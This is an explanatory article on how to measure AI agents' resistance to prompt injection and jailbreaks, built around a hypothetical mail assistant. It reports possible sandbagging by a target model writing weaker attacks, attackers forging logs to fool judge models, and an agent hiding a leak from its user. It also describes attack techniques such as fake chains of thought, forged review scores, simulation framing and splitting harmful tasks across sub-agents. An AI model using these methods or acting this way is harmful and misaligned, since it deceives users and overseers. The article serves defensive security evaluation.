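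Models with similar overall rates can have quite different weaknesses. In a larger repetition with 60 battles per defender, the attackers got Opus to reveal an earlier user's password 30 times, GPT-5.4 six times and Gemini three times. In one battle, Opus declined to share the password and then printed it while explaining how to write passwords in a database address. But Gemini accepted the conference paper 26 times, GPT-5.4 once and Opus never. In one case, Gemini accepted it because the authors' reply contained forged review scores.

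The program that runs the attacker model also affects how often attacks succeed. It controls what the model sees, how earlier attempts are remembered and when to stop. Jain and colleagues held a contest in which every attacker and defender used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The success rates of the best and worst attacking programs differed by 23.3 percentage points.

### Asking the target why an attack failed

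An attacker that learns from failure has to work out why the last attack failed and then write the next one. Kang and colleagues call these steps criticism and proposal, and they tested whether the target itself could do either. After a failed attack, they asked the target, in the same session, to explain why the attack had failed. They then had either the target or a separate attacker write the next attack, and ran it against the target in a fresh session.

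The experiments used simulated telecom, workflow, customer-management and coding tasks, and a program checked whether the harm had occurred. Within each comparison, the same underlying model filled every role, so differences in model strength don't explain the results. The table shows the share of tasks in which an attack succeeded. In direct misuse, the attacker is the user.

| Who explains the failure | Who writes the next attack | Direct misuse | Indirect injection | Overall |
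| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A separate critic | A separate attacker | 73.1% | 49.4% | 57.3% |
| The target | A separate attacker | 76.0% | 56.8% | 63.2% |
| The target | The target | 53.7% | 42.8% | 46.2% |

The target is a good critic because its session still contains the instructions, the tool results and sometimes the reasoning behind its decision, while a separate critic has only what the testing program passes on. If the mail assistant doesn't send the lease, the checker may have blocked the mail, the reader may have ignored the planted text, or the search may never have found the message. The user sees the same result in each case, but the attacker should respond differently to each. When Kang and colleagues removed the reasoning from the target's session before asking for its criticism, later attacks succeeded 6 to 17 percentage points less often.

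The target is a poor proposer partly because it refuses. The share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8% when the target had to write the next attack. But in one set-up with GPT-5.1, the success rate for direct misuse fell from 85.5% to 60.6% even though only 3.6% of tasks had a refusal. Kang and colleagues think the model may have written weaker attacks than it could have, though they don't claim to know why.

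The study doesn't report how many attempts the attackers had, and its detailed tables for direct attacks on the telecom and workflow tasks contain the same numbers, which looks like a copying error. With GPT-5.5, having the target explain and a separate attacker write was again the best arrangement in all four set-ups. But in three of them, having the target do both jobs worked slightly better than using a separate critic and attacker, so the finding about criticism seems more reliable than the finding about proposals.

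A tester can use this method on any test build, but a real attacker needs a practice copy where they can question the model afterwards. Whether the method belongs in the test therefore depends on whether the threat model includes an attacker with such a copy.

### The target as a tool

In the experiments above, a program passes each attack to the target and returns the response. Wallace and colleagues instead let the attacker decide when and how to query the target. Their attacker has a terminal, where it can write files and run programs, and a tool that inserts a file's contents into the target's input. The tool returns what the target did, and sometimes the verdicts of judging models and the probability of each token in the response.

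The attacker can run small experiments. In one example, the target had to report the first car brand in a message, and the attacker's goal was to make it report a later one. The attacker wrote five versions of a misleading message and a script that tested each version five times. Four versions worked every time and the fifth worked once, so the attacker submitted one of the four. In another case, the attacker found a secret PIN by repeatedly dividing the possible numbers into groups and testing which group contained the PIN.

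Wallace and colleagues compared this with independent attempts, using an internal model without special training as the attacker. For the same number of queries to the target, the attacker succeeded more often with the tool, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

### How GPT-Red learned to attack

GPT-Red had this kind of tool and was also trained to use it. Wallace and colleagues started with GPT-5.5 and trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and its defenders improve by competing against each other. One round works as follows.

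1. The training program picks a task, such as researching a question on the web or fixing some code, and a defender model to do it. Most of the tasks come from OpenAI's ordinary training.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, such as the body of an email, and a harmful goal, such as deleting a directory or sending private data to a stranger's server.
3. GPT-Red receives the goal and usually also the user's latest message and the original text at that place. It tries out attacks on the defender and submits one.
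4. Programs and language models check that the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns no reward.
5. The training program inserts a valid attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. Reinforcement learning then adjusts both models.

The rules in step 4 are necessary because a model rewarded for success will also learn to cheat. For example, GPT-Red is not allowed to edit the file that holds the user's standing instructions to the agent, and its text may have to fit the format or length of a normal tool response. If it replaces an image, the new one must still contain the facts the user needs. In jailbreak tasks, Wallace and colleagues reject messages that already contain the harmful material and only ask for something like a translation,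 because the attacker would learn nothing new from the answer.

The defender's reward prevents another kind of cheating. A defender that had only to resist attacks could learn to ignore everything it reads.

In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack, since it had little reason to look for another while that one kept working. Wallace and colleagues therefore used several defenders that were good at resisting different attacks, so the attacker had to find each one's weakness. It also helped that the defenders were learning, because whenever they learned to resist an attack, its success rate dropped and the attacker had to find a new one. An attacker trained against defenders that did not learn became better at beating those models, but worse against others and more repetitive.

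Early in training, the attacker mostly told models to ignore their instructions. Later it wrote what Wallace and colleagues call a fake chain of thought, which is text that imitated the defender's private reasoning so that the defender mistook the attacker's plan for its own.

Researchers had trained attackers before GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues mention several examples of earlier work, including Google's 2025 report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* and PISmith, a 2026 attacker trained by reinforcement learning. They say the attackers in this work either had no special training or were trained for narrow goals in a few environments. Training GPT-Red took about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

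### GPT-Red against human attackers

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by using scenarios from a public contest held in late 2025. In that contest, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The security company Gray Swan ran the contest with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. NIST, the US standards agency, considers such contests a unique way to assess how well AI systems resist attack.

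The 41 scenarios involved agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Contestants saw the conversation up to the point where their text would appear and knew which action they had to cause. In most scenarios, the agent's reply also had to show the user no sign of the attack. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, contestants' attacks succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all of them. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts until the contest ended, so the contestants hadn't run out of attacks.

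For the comparison, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios on its own computers, and GPT-Red wrote new attacks on GPT-5.1. In its announcement, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people succeeded in 13%. GPT-5.5 did much better when it could call the target as a tool than when it wrote a single attack, but not as well as GPT-Red.

Another test suggests that GPT-Red's training helped beyond what tool access alone provides. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same tools and ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent. Each attacker had three runs. The two did about equally well on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress while GPT-Red continued.

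The difference between 84% and 13% probably exaggerates GPT-Red's advantage over people. The contestants could switch between models and did not know the models' names, and GPT-5.1 was added only for the second main round. GPT-Red could concentrate on GPT-5.1 and had trained against other models from the same company. The contest's organisers had also chosen the goals and where the attacks would be placed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

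In the same scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new OpenAI model and was below 4% of attempts for GPT-5.6. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the low rate shows that the model had learned to resist this attacker and is weaker evidence about other attackers. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on strong attacks and whole groups of tasks that they had kept out of its training. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. The announcement's failure rate of 0.05% applies only to direct injections, which an attacker types into the chat.

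OpenAI trained the attacker and the targets, rebuilt the contest and scored the results. It keeps GPT-Red internal so that criminals can't use it, which also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. Outsiders can still attack GPT-5.6 with their own attackers, and a successful attack would be more informative than another failure by GPT-Red.

### Several attackers and shared blind spots

A tester can use several attackers to try to make up for one attacker's narrow range of ideas. Jain and colleagues report that their three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. This doesn't show that the attackers had different ideas, because any two attacks with different wording counted as distinct, and the three together had three times as many battles. The best attacker might have found just as many distinct attacks with that many battles.

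It is more useful to count the scenarios in which an attacker won at least once. In the full results, the three attackers together beat Opus in seven scenarios, GPT-5.4 in nine and Gemini in 12. The best single attacker beat them in seven, eight and nine respectively, so the extra attackers helped against Gemini but hardly helped against the other two.

One of the added scenarios is a game in which the attacker claims to be the game master to get goods for free. Opus failed in all 15 of its battles, including five against Gemini, while GPT-5.4 won all five of its battles against Gemini. In a later experiment, however, Opus beat Gemini in 10 of 15 battles in the same scenario, so its five earlier failures were poor evidence of what it could do.

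If the attacker and target come from the same model family, they may also share a blind spot, as two filters built on the same model can. The attacker would then fail to generate some attacks that would work on the target. The overall success rates show no sign of this problem.

| Attacker | Against Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
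| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |

Gemini was much better at attacking itself than at attacking the others. In the larger repetition, it beat itself in 15 of 20 battles with the conference paper, while Opus beat it in 11 and GPT-5.4 beat it in none. A model may be good at finding what would persuade a copy of itself. The table can't rule out shared blind spots, because it counts only attacks that some model produced. If the mail assistant's checker runs on Claude, it would be sensible to use at least one attacking model from another company.

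The choice of attacker affected the results more than the choice of target. Opus won 53 of its 315 battles as an attacker, and GPT-5.4 won 17. Replacing GPT-5.4 with Opus would make the same application look about three times as vulnerable.

### Refusal and cost

Jain and colleagues point out that an attacker model may refuse to write certain attacks. If the testing program counts each refusal as a failed attack, the target looks safer than it is, so testers should record refusals separately. They can also use a model that has not been trained to refuse, as Wallace and colleagues did in some of their experiments, but testers outside the developer often can't get one as capable as the leading models. An attacker model may also write deliberately weak attacks, which are harder to deal with than refusals because they look like real attempts that failed.

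Testing with an existing model takes fairly little computation. The 945 battles needed about 26,000 calls to models and, by Jain and colleagues' estimate, 110 million tokens. They produced 108 successes, or one for every 122 rounds. Most testers cannot train an attacker like GPT-Red or run the largest kind of search. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an automatic search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip.

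### Attacks that people find

It is hard to name an attack that only a person or only a model could have invented. In its announcement, OpenAI presents the fake chain of thought as a discovery by an early version of GPT-Red, but contestants in 2025 also used it. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the contestants' attempts into 27 strategies, and the fake chain of thought had the highest success rate, 4.3% over nearly 14,000 entries.

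Human attackers start from a wider range of ideas than attacker models do. The most versatile attack in the contest told the agent that it was inside a simulation and gave it imaginary controls. With small changes, it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and all 63 successful versions came from one contestant. Three other templates that worked in several scenarios each came from one person. An attacker model that keeps trying the same few ideas could easily miss such a template, and running it again might not help.

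Testers can reuse a known attack on other targets. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 in the contest worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, whereas attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. This suggests practising on the most resistant model available. However, when Jain and colleagues took attacks that had worked on Opus 4.6 and replayed them on GPT-5.4 and Gemini, the attacks succeeded in only 14% and 8% of trials, respectively.

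People can also question the task they are given. GPT-Red received a goal and a place for its text, and Jain and colleagues' attackers received a scenario. Neither had to look for another way into the system. An attacker model allowed to send the mail assistant three emails will try to make them persuasive. A person might notice that the user's address book accepts updates from a contact list shared with the neighbours, add an address to that list under the landlord's name, and wait for the next request. The attacker model can't use this route unless the tester has thought of it and included it in the threat model.

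## Deciding what counts as a success and counting it

The attack through the shared contact list would expose a gap in the mail assistant's threat model, which permits any address listed in the address book under a name the user gives. If the attacker has put his own address in the address book under the landlord's name, sending him the lease doesn't count as a forbidden outcome. The tester can close the gap by copying the address book before the attack and checking recipients against the copy.

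### Checking with a program

A program can read the outgoing server's record after each run and count a success if any message meets both of these conditions:

1. A recipient is not on the list of permitted addresses for that scenario. The tester writes the user's requests, so the tester can also write this list, and the program doesn't have to work out who "my landlord" is.
2. The message has a private document attached, or its body contains a passage from one.

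Leaving out such details can ruin a measurement. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted. The user's own task often needed the same tool, so an agent that ignored the attack and did its job could count as compromised. Across the records of 258 attack runs, Shaw found a success rate of 21.7% when scoring by tool name alone and 1.2% when the program also checked what the agent had done with the tool. The equivalent mistake in the mail assistant would be to count every sent message as a leak.

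The benchmark had also failed to deliver 39 of its 43 attack texts, so it mostly repeated one crude attack. The reported attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, was 62.8%. In the corrected test the rate was zero, although the model had read the planted text in 41 of the 43 scenarios. Shaw used only fixed attacks and warns that this result doesn't mean the model is safe. The audit covers one benchmark, so it shows that such errors can be large but not how common they are. Shaw's replacement program won't start if the agent's task would never lead it to the planted text, or if the attacker's goal could not occur. In the mail assistant, the tester can check the log to confirm that the reader received the attacker's message.

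Even a careful search for copied passages will miss a leak if the assistant summarises the lease in its own words or translates it. The tester can put odd invented facts in the private documents, such as a rent of €1,183.47, and search for those too. This catches many summaries, but not those that leave out the invented facts.

The tester also has to decide how to treat partial successes, such as when the assistant emails the attacker but attaches a restaurant menu. *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses a strict count, which requires the complete harmful action with the right details, and a relaxed one, which also includes failed attempts. According to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), the web-agent benchmark WASP makes a similar distinction. Emailing the menu does not meet the definition of the forbidden outcome, but it shows that the attacker has some control over where mail goes, so it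 is worth recording separately.

### Judge models and human reviewers

A judge model can handle questions that are hard to put into code, such as whether a paragraph reveals something private.

In AgentRedBench, Dingeto and Leeney used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge but left little room for interpretation, because each scenario specifies a string, web address or destination that shows the attack has worked. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to answer any urgent mail, and a planted message contains an instruction to send the reply to a different address. The attack succeeds if the agent sends its reply there. In another, the reply goes to the right person, and the attack succeeds if it contains a code that the attacker supplied. A program could check both conditions and would be safer than a model, because the attacker's wording can't influence its result.

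Haiku was judging attacks it had written itself, so Dingeto and Leeney had GPT-5.4 judge 178 of the attempts again. The two models agreed 92.1% of the time on whether there was harm. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.4 found harm where Haiku had found none, so Haiku does not seem to have favoured its own attacks.

The success rates still depend on how one counts the verdicts. AgentRedBench's main results count partial successes as successes. In the test of the detector, attacks on undefended Haiku worked 87.1% of the time with partial successes included and 75.5% without them. The paper also gives conflicting rules for scenarios in which the attacker failed to produce a valid attack. One rule leaves them out and the other counts them as failed attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 14 such scenarios out of 215, and its rate is 34% if they are left out and 32% if they count as failed attacks.

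Judges do much worse when success is less concrete. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judge models with people on answers to harmful requests. The researchers collected 6,642 answers that another judge had marked as harmful, and people considered only 1,437 of them harmful. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the four judges were right only slightly more than half the time. The selection makes the judges look worse than they would on all answers, because it leaves out the plain refusals that the first judge recognised. But a success rate is based on the answers a judge marks as harmful, so mistakes about these matter most.

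Human reviewers are slow and expensive, and they need a precise definition of a harmful answer. The reviewers in this study had to pass a ten-question quiz, and the researchers checked 90 of their labels and agreed with 95% of them. An answer counted as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. A tester who wants to know whether the attacker obtained working instructions would need different labels.

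For the mail assistant, a program can check every run. A person can then read all the successes to find false ones and a random sample of the failures to look for missed leaks.

### Attackers that learn to fool the judge

Suppose a judge wrongly reports a success in 1% of failed attempts, and its errors are independent. An attacker who makes 100 attempts then has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one reported success, even if no attack can defeat the design. Such errors can inflate the measured success rate of Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to a request and tries again, because it may make thousands of attempts. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for the judge's errors and the lowest afterwards.

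An attacker that gets the judge's score after each attempt keeps whatever scores well, and text that confuses the judge can score as well as text that defeats the design. In the mail assistant, a planted email might contain a forged server log showing that the lease went to the attacker. If the judge reads the email as part of the record, it may treat the log as real. The attacker then raises its score by improving the forgery, without ever obtaining the lease. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that tests of 15 ways to manipulate judge models exposed significant vulnerabilities, including some in a judge that Alibaba runs on its commercial platform.

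The best protection is to take the final verdict from something the attacker can't write to, such as the outgoing server's record. A judge model can still guide the search by rating how close each attempt came. Where only a model can give the verdict, the tester should use a different model from the one that guided the attacker and have people check the reported successes. If a judge reports success in 30% of scenarios and reviewers confirm half of those, the corrected rate is 15%. This correction removes false successes but doesn't add real successes the judge missed.

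### Judges that agree

Another common safeguard is to use several judges and see whether they agree. In *AdversaBench*, Khandelwal (2026) had three judge models decide whether Llama 3.1 8B had failed at tasks in reasoning, following instructions and using tools. Each pair of judges agreed on 80–87% of the answers.

Cohen's kappa compares such a figure with the agreement one would expect by chance:

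κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each judge gave its verdicts at random, at its usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. One judge in AdversaBench answered "fail" about 97% of the time and another 90%, so by chance they would agree on 0.97 × 0.90 + 0.03 × 0.10, or about 87% of answers. They did agree on 87%, and kappa was −0.05. For the other pairs it was −0.05 and −0.11.

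Khandelwal deliberately chose a weak model, so nearly every answer was a failure. The three judges gave only seven "pass" verdicts in total, each on a different answer, so whenever one judge passed an answer, the other two failed it. Seven passes are too few to show whether the judges can recognise an answer that deserves to pass. The study is also small, and some of its percentages fit the 30 tasks of an earlier pilot rather than the stated 45. The judges never disagreed about reasoning but split on five of the 15 instruction-following tasks. One of those tasks asked for both a summary in exactly three sentences and a detailed explanation, so it is unclear what a correct answer would have been.

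Dingeto and Leeney's two judges had a kappa of 0.84. About half of the attempts they judged were harmful, so chance agreement would have been only about 50%. But if the mail assistant resists 99% of attacks, a judge that always answers "no leak" will be right 99% of the time. A tester should therefore try out a judge on a set with plenty of known successes and known failures, and report its error rate on each. Even a high kappa shows only that the judges agree with each other. For some types of request in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were almost unanimous and usually wrong.

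### Attempts, scenarios and tries

Suppose a tester runs 40 scenarios with ten attempts each, and 12 of the 400 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 3%. The success rate per scenario is the share of scenarios with at least one success, and it depends on how the 12 successes are spread across the scenarios.

| Where the 12 successes occurred | Per attempt | Per scenario, within ten attempts |
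| --- | --- | --- |
| In 12 different scenarios | 3% | 30% |
| In only three scenarios | 3% | 7.5% |

The earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, gives 26% for p = 3% and k = 10. Besides independence, it assumes the same 3% chance of success in every scenario, which fits the first row fairly well. In the second row, attempts worked 40% of the time in three scenarios and never in the other 37, so the formula gives more than three times the observed rate. The formula tends to overestimate when some scenarios are easier than others, because many successes are repeats in scenarios where the attacker has already succeeded.

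The error can be large. In Dingeto and Leeney's tests, a single attack text worked in 55.2% of 96 scenarios. The formula predicts that three tries would raise this to 91%, but repeating the same text up to three times raised it only to 68.8%. When the attacker rewrote the text after each failure, the rate was 77.1%, although with so few scenarios the improvement over repetition could be due to chance.

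An attacker that learns can also succeed more often than the formula predicts. Jain and colleagues' attackers never beat Claude Opus 4.6 in the first round, so the formula would predict a success rate of zero for any number of rounds, but they won some battles in later rounds.

A tester who has stored the result of every attempt can avoid assuming that all scenarios are equally hard. If b of the M attempts in a scenario succeeded, the chance that k of them picked at random include at least one success is

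1 − C(M − b, k) / C(M, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With four successes in ten attempts, three random attempts have an 83% chance of including one. The tester calculates this for each scenario and takes the average. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which uses this method, warns that the result describes an attacker's k tries only if the attempts really differ. In one set-up it examines, the same text went to the same model a hundred times, with the model's randomness switched off, so the extra attempts added almost nothing.

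*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) estimates the success rate for more attempts than anyone has made. It gives each request its own chance of success and uses a few attempts on each to estimate how these chances are distributed. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead considers the share of requests on which all k attempts succeed. This measure is useful for an attacker who can practise at length but has only one try at the victim, because he needs a text that works reliably.

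### When two success rates can be compared

In the NeurIPS 2025 position paper *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft argue that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They treat an observed rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what truly counts as success, which goals attackers pursue, and the conditions they work under.

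They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the underlying probabilities to be worth comparing. For example, if more patients survive two years with one medical treatment than survive three years with another, that doesn't show the first treatment is better. The second, measurement validity, requires each observed rate to be an accurate estimate of its underlying probability.

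One published comparison of jailbreaks fails the first condition. It reported a success rate of 89% for a method that varies the model's settings and 31% for GCG. The first method generated 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG got only one. If each answer has even a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. So the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

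Chouldechova and colleagues also tried repeating requests without a jailbreak. They sent 160 requests from an earlier study to Llama 2 7B up to 50 times each, with its answers set to be highly random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the gap isn't exact, but much of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from many tries.

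The requests used in a test can make its measurements invalid. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. A review of the ten about political activities found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's rules if a model complied.

It can also fail because of the judge. If α is the true success rate, the expected observed rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

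where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose attacks on two systems both truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. If its TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% on the first system but 90% and 30% on the second, the observed rates will be 46% and 60%. The second system looks less secure only because the judge makes different mistakes about it. In a published example that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, changing the judge reversed the order of two models. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

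These conditions apply to comparisons of rates. A tester who just wants to know whether the mail assistant can leak the lease needs only one confirmed leak.

### Two designs for the mail assistant

Suppose a company is choosing between two designs for the mail assistant. Design A, the one described so far, uses a language model as the checker. Design B replaces the checker with a rule in code, as in CaMeL. If the address for a private document came from an email, the code asks the user to confirm the address before sending. The tester reports that attacks succeeded in 30% of scenarios against A and 5% against B.

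The attack success rates for designs A and B can't be meaningfully compared if A's counts a success in any of ten attempts and B's allows only one attempt. Both tests also need to use the same definition of a leak, the same underlying model and the same mix of user requests. If the tester kept only the scenarios in which an attack had worked on A, A will look less secure than it is.

The attacker should have the same knowledge, feedback and budget in both tests, but the attack texts should differ. B has no checker, so an email written to mislead A's checker isn't adapted to B. Reusing it would make the test adaptive for A but a fixed benchmark for B.

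The judge may also make different mistakes about the two designs. In A, the record may show a proposed mail to the attacker followed by the checker's refusal, and a judge model might count the proposal as a leak. In B, the record would show a question to the user instead. Reading the outgoing server's record avoids this problem.

Finally, B's success rate depends on the simulated user. If that user confirms everything, the rule gives no protection, and if the user always refuses, B will look safer than it would be with real people. The tester could run B with both kinds of user and report both rates.

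### Usefulness and false alarms

B might also have reached 5% by refusing to send most mail. A design that blocked every action would never be defeated, but it would be useless. The tester therefore has to measure usefulness in the same test, with the same build and settings. Otherwise a developer could measure security with a strict filter and usefulness with a lenient one.

AgentDojo reports the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack, the share of tasks completed under attack, and the attack success rate. *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) defines task completion under attack as the share of attacked runs in which the agent still does what the user asked. An attack can succeed even when the agent completes the task, as *SecOPD* (2026) notes. An attacked run of the mail assistant can end in four ways.

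| | No leak | Leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task completed | The lease goes only to the right office | The lease goes to the right office and a copy goes to the attacker |
| Task not completed | Nothing goes out | The lease goes only to the attacker |

Dingeto and Leeney also use a joint score that counts only runs in which the attack failed and the agent completed the task. A design that refuses everything scores zero. The top-right outcome may be the hardest for a user to notice. In Shaw's test of GPT-5.6 Terra without a defence, only one attack succeeded, and the agent told the user that the task was done without mentioning what else it had done.

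A false alarm occurs when the design blocks a harmless action, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless tasks that fail because of one. Some tasks would fail anyway, so the tester also has to run the same tasks without the defence. Shaw criticises the audited benchmark for treating every failed task as a false rejection, but Shaw's own formula has the same problem. It gives undefended GPT-5.6 Terra a false-rejection rate of 7.7%, or four of 52 tasks, although no defence was running. With a judge model reviewing each action, six tasks failed, so the judge probably caused about two of the failures.

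Shaw's program also counts a task as complete if the agent used all the required tools, so a mail assistant that sent the lease to the wrong person would pass. The check for usefulness needs to be as detailed as the check for a leak, and should verify that the assistant sent the right document to the right address.

An agent that does very little can look secure, just as a broken test build can. In *Render Before Reading*, no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default prompt, but the agent often put off payments when the instructions were vague. The researchers therefore told it to act without asking for clarification. In Shaw's study, the small model Qwen2.5-Coder 7B made no valid tool calls in ten easy tasks, and Shaw reports its security as unmeasurable.

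The test may make a task impossible. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo case in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the planted text has replaced the bill's contents. No agent could complete that task, however good its defence. In the mail assistant, the attacker's message should therefore arrive alongside the landlord's real one instead of replacing it.

Developers can make most filters stricter or more lenient, so a fair test compares designs at similar false-alarm rates. The tester could adjust A's checker until it raises as many false alarms as B's rule and then attack both designs. The tester should still report the share of ordinary tasks completed alongside the result, because a design can fail tasks without blocking anything. CaMeL did this when its planner had to write the whole program before seeing any data.

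## What a successful attack shows

Suppose the attacker has again forged the landlord's last message, and the user asks the mail assistant to send the lease to the address in it. The message gives the attacker's address and says that the office has moved and the tenant confirmed the change by phone. The reader repeats all of this in its answer. The checker reads the whole answer and approves the mail, so the lease goes to the attacker.

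If this happens again when the tester restores the mailbox and repeats the attack, the test build isn't secure in the sense its proposers claimed. They said that a private document would never reach an address outside the permitted list, which here contains only the landlord's real office. One reproduced success within the threat model refutes that. Models answer partly at random, so the attack may fail on some runs, but three successes in ten would still refute the claim.

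To repeat an attack exactly, the tester has to record its conditions. *MetaPI* (2026), which turns ordinary agent benchmarks into prompt injection tests, stores each result under a key computed from everything that could change the result. Those inputs include the attack text and its position, the defence, the system prompt, the step limit and a fingerprint of every model involved.

### Ruling out other causes

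The success doesn't count against the design yet, because a mistake in the test could have produced it.

The outgoing server's record confirms that this attack succeeded, because it shows the lease attached to an email to the attacker. A judge model's verdict would need more checking, because it can be wrong. In one run from the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), an agent's commands echoed the planted text and a judge model called the agent compromised, but a program found that the agent had changed no password, leaked no file and committed nothing for the attacker. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) had a model flag doubtful verdicts and two researchers inspect them. They corrected 15 scoring errors and made 20 corrections to the scoring program. When they checked a tenth of the remaining logs, they still found discrepancies in 7% of those.

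When an attack succeeds, the attacker may have done something the threat model forbids. In this case, the log shows that the attacker sent one message, which the threat model allows, and changed nothing else. If it had also edited the address book, the attack would have shown a weakness against a more powerful attacker than the one the claim covers.

An attack may succeed because the programmer connected the parts wrongly, so the tester compares what each part received with what the plan allows. If the checker had received the landlord's whole message, the fault might have been in the code. In this run, the checker received the proposed mail and the reader's answer, as the plan prescribes.

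The test build may differ from the real system in a way that helps the attacker, for example in how it identifies a message's sender. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that attacks on GPT-4o in a benchmark called ASB succeeded 74% of the time, but only 9% after the researchers removed a feature that forced the attack tool into the test. To check whether an attack on the mail assistant depends on such a difference, the tester could repeat it on an account with a real provider.

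It is still possible that the checker's underlying model is unusually easy to fool and that a better one would have blocked the mail. The tester has to run the design with other models to find out, because examining this one run more closely can't settle the question.

### Separating the design from the model

To find out how much the design and the model each contribute, the tester changes one while keeping the other fixed. The tasks, the tools and the attacker's budget stay the same, but the attacker starts a new search for each combination of design and model.

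Another example uses two designs unrelated to the mail assistants compared earlier. Design A has no checker, and design B adds one that runs on the same model as the rest of the application. The tester builds each design with model X and with model Y. Attacks succeed in the following shares of scenarios.

| | Model X | Model Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design A | 60% | 58% |
| Design B | 12% | 55% |

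Design B lowers the success rate by 48 percentage points with model X but by only three with model Y, and with 100 scenarios in each cell, chance could easily produce a gap that small. B's advantage therefore depends on pairing it with X. Perhaps X is better than Y at recognising attacks when it acts as a checker.

A tester who used only X would have wrongly concluded that B is the better design, and one who tested only design A would have wrongly concluded that the choice of model hardly matters. Neither tester's results would have revealed the mistake. The proposers can still claim that B resists attack better than A on X, but they would have to test again if they replaced X or its maker updated it.

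Hagag and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave 100 harmful browser tasks to a single agent and to a system in which a planner divides the work between two specialists. The attacker is the user, so these tests concern misuse, not injection. The table shows the share of tasks in which each setup fully achieved the harmful goal.

| Underlying model | Single agent | Planner and two specialists |
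| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 40% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 42% |

The researchers think dividing a task hides its purpose. A single agent receives the whole harmful request and often refuses, but a specialist may get only an instruction to fill in a form. With Qwen3-VL, the share of tasks refused during planning fell from 82% with a single agent to 23% with specialists. GPT-5.4 refused nearly all the tasks in both designs.

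The ranking of designs also depended on the task. With GPT-4o and four specialists, the system achieved the harmful goal in 31% of browser tasks when a planner directed the specialists and in 16% when they worked in a fixed order. In tasks that involved writing malicious code, the rates were 17.5% with the planner and 42.5% with the fixed order. How well a defence works can likewise depend on the type of attack. In *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), monitoring each action lowered a compromised agent's success rate by 60 percentage points on a coding task but gave no measurable protection against agents that secretly cooperated.

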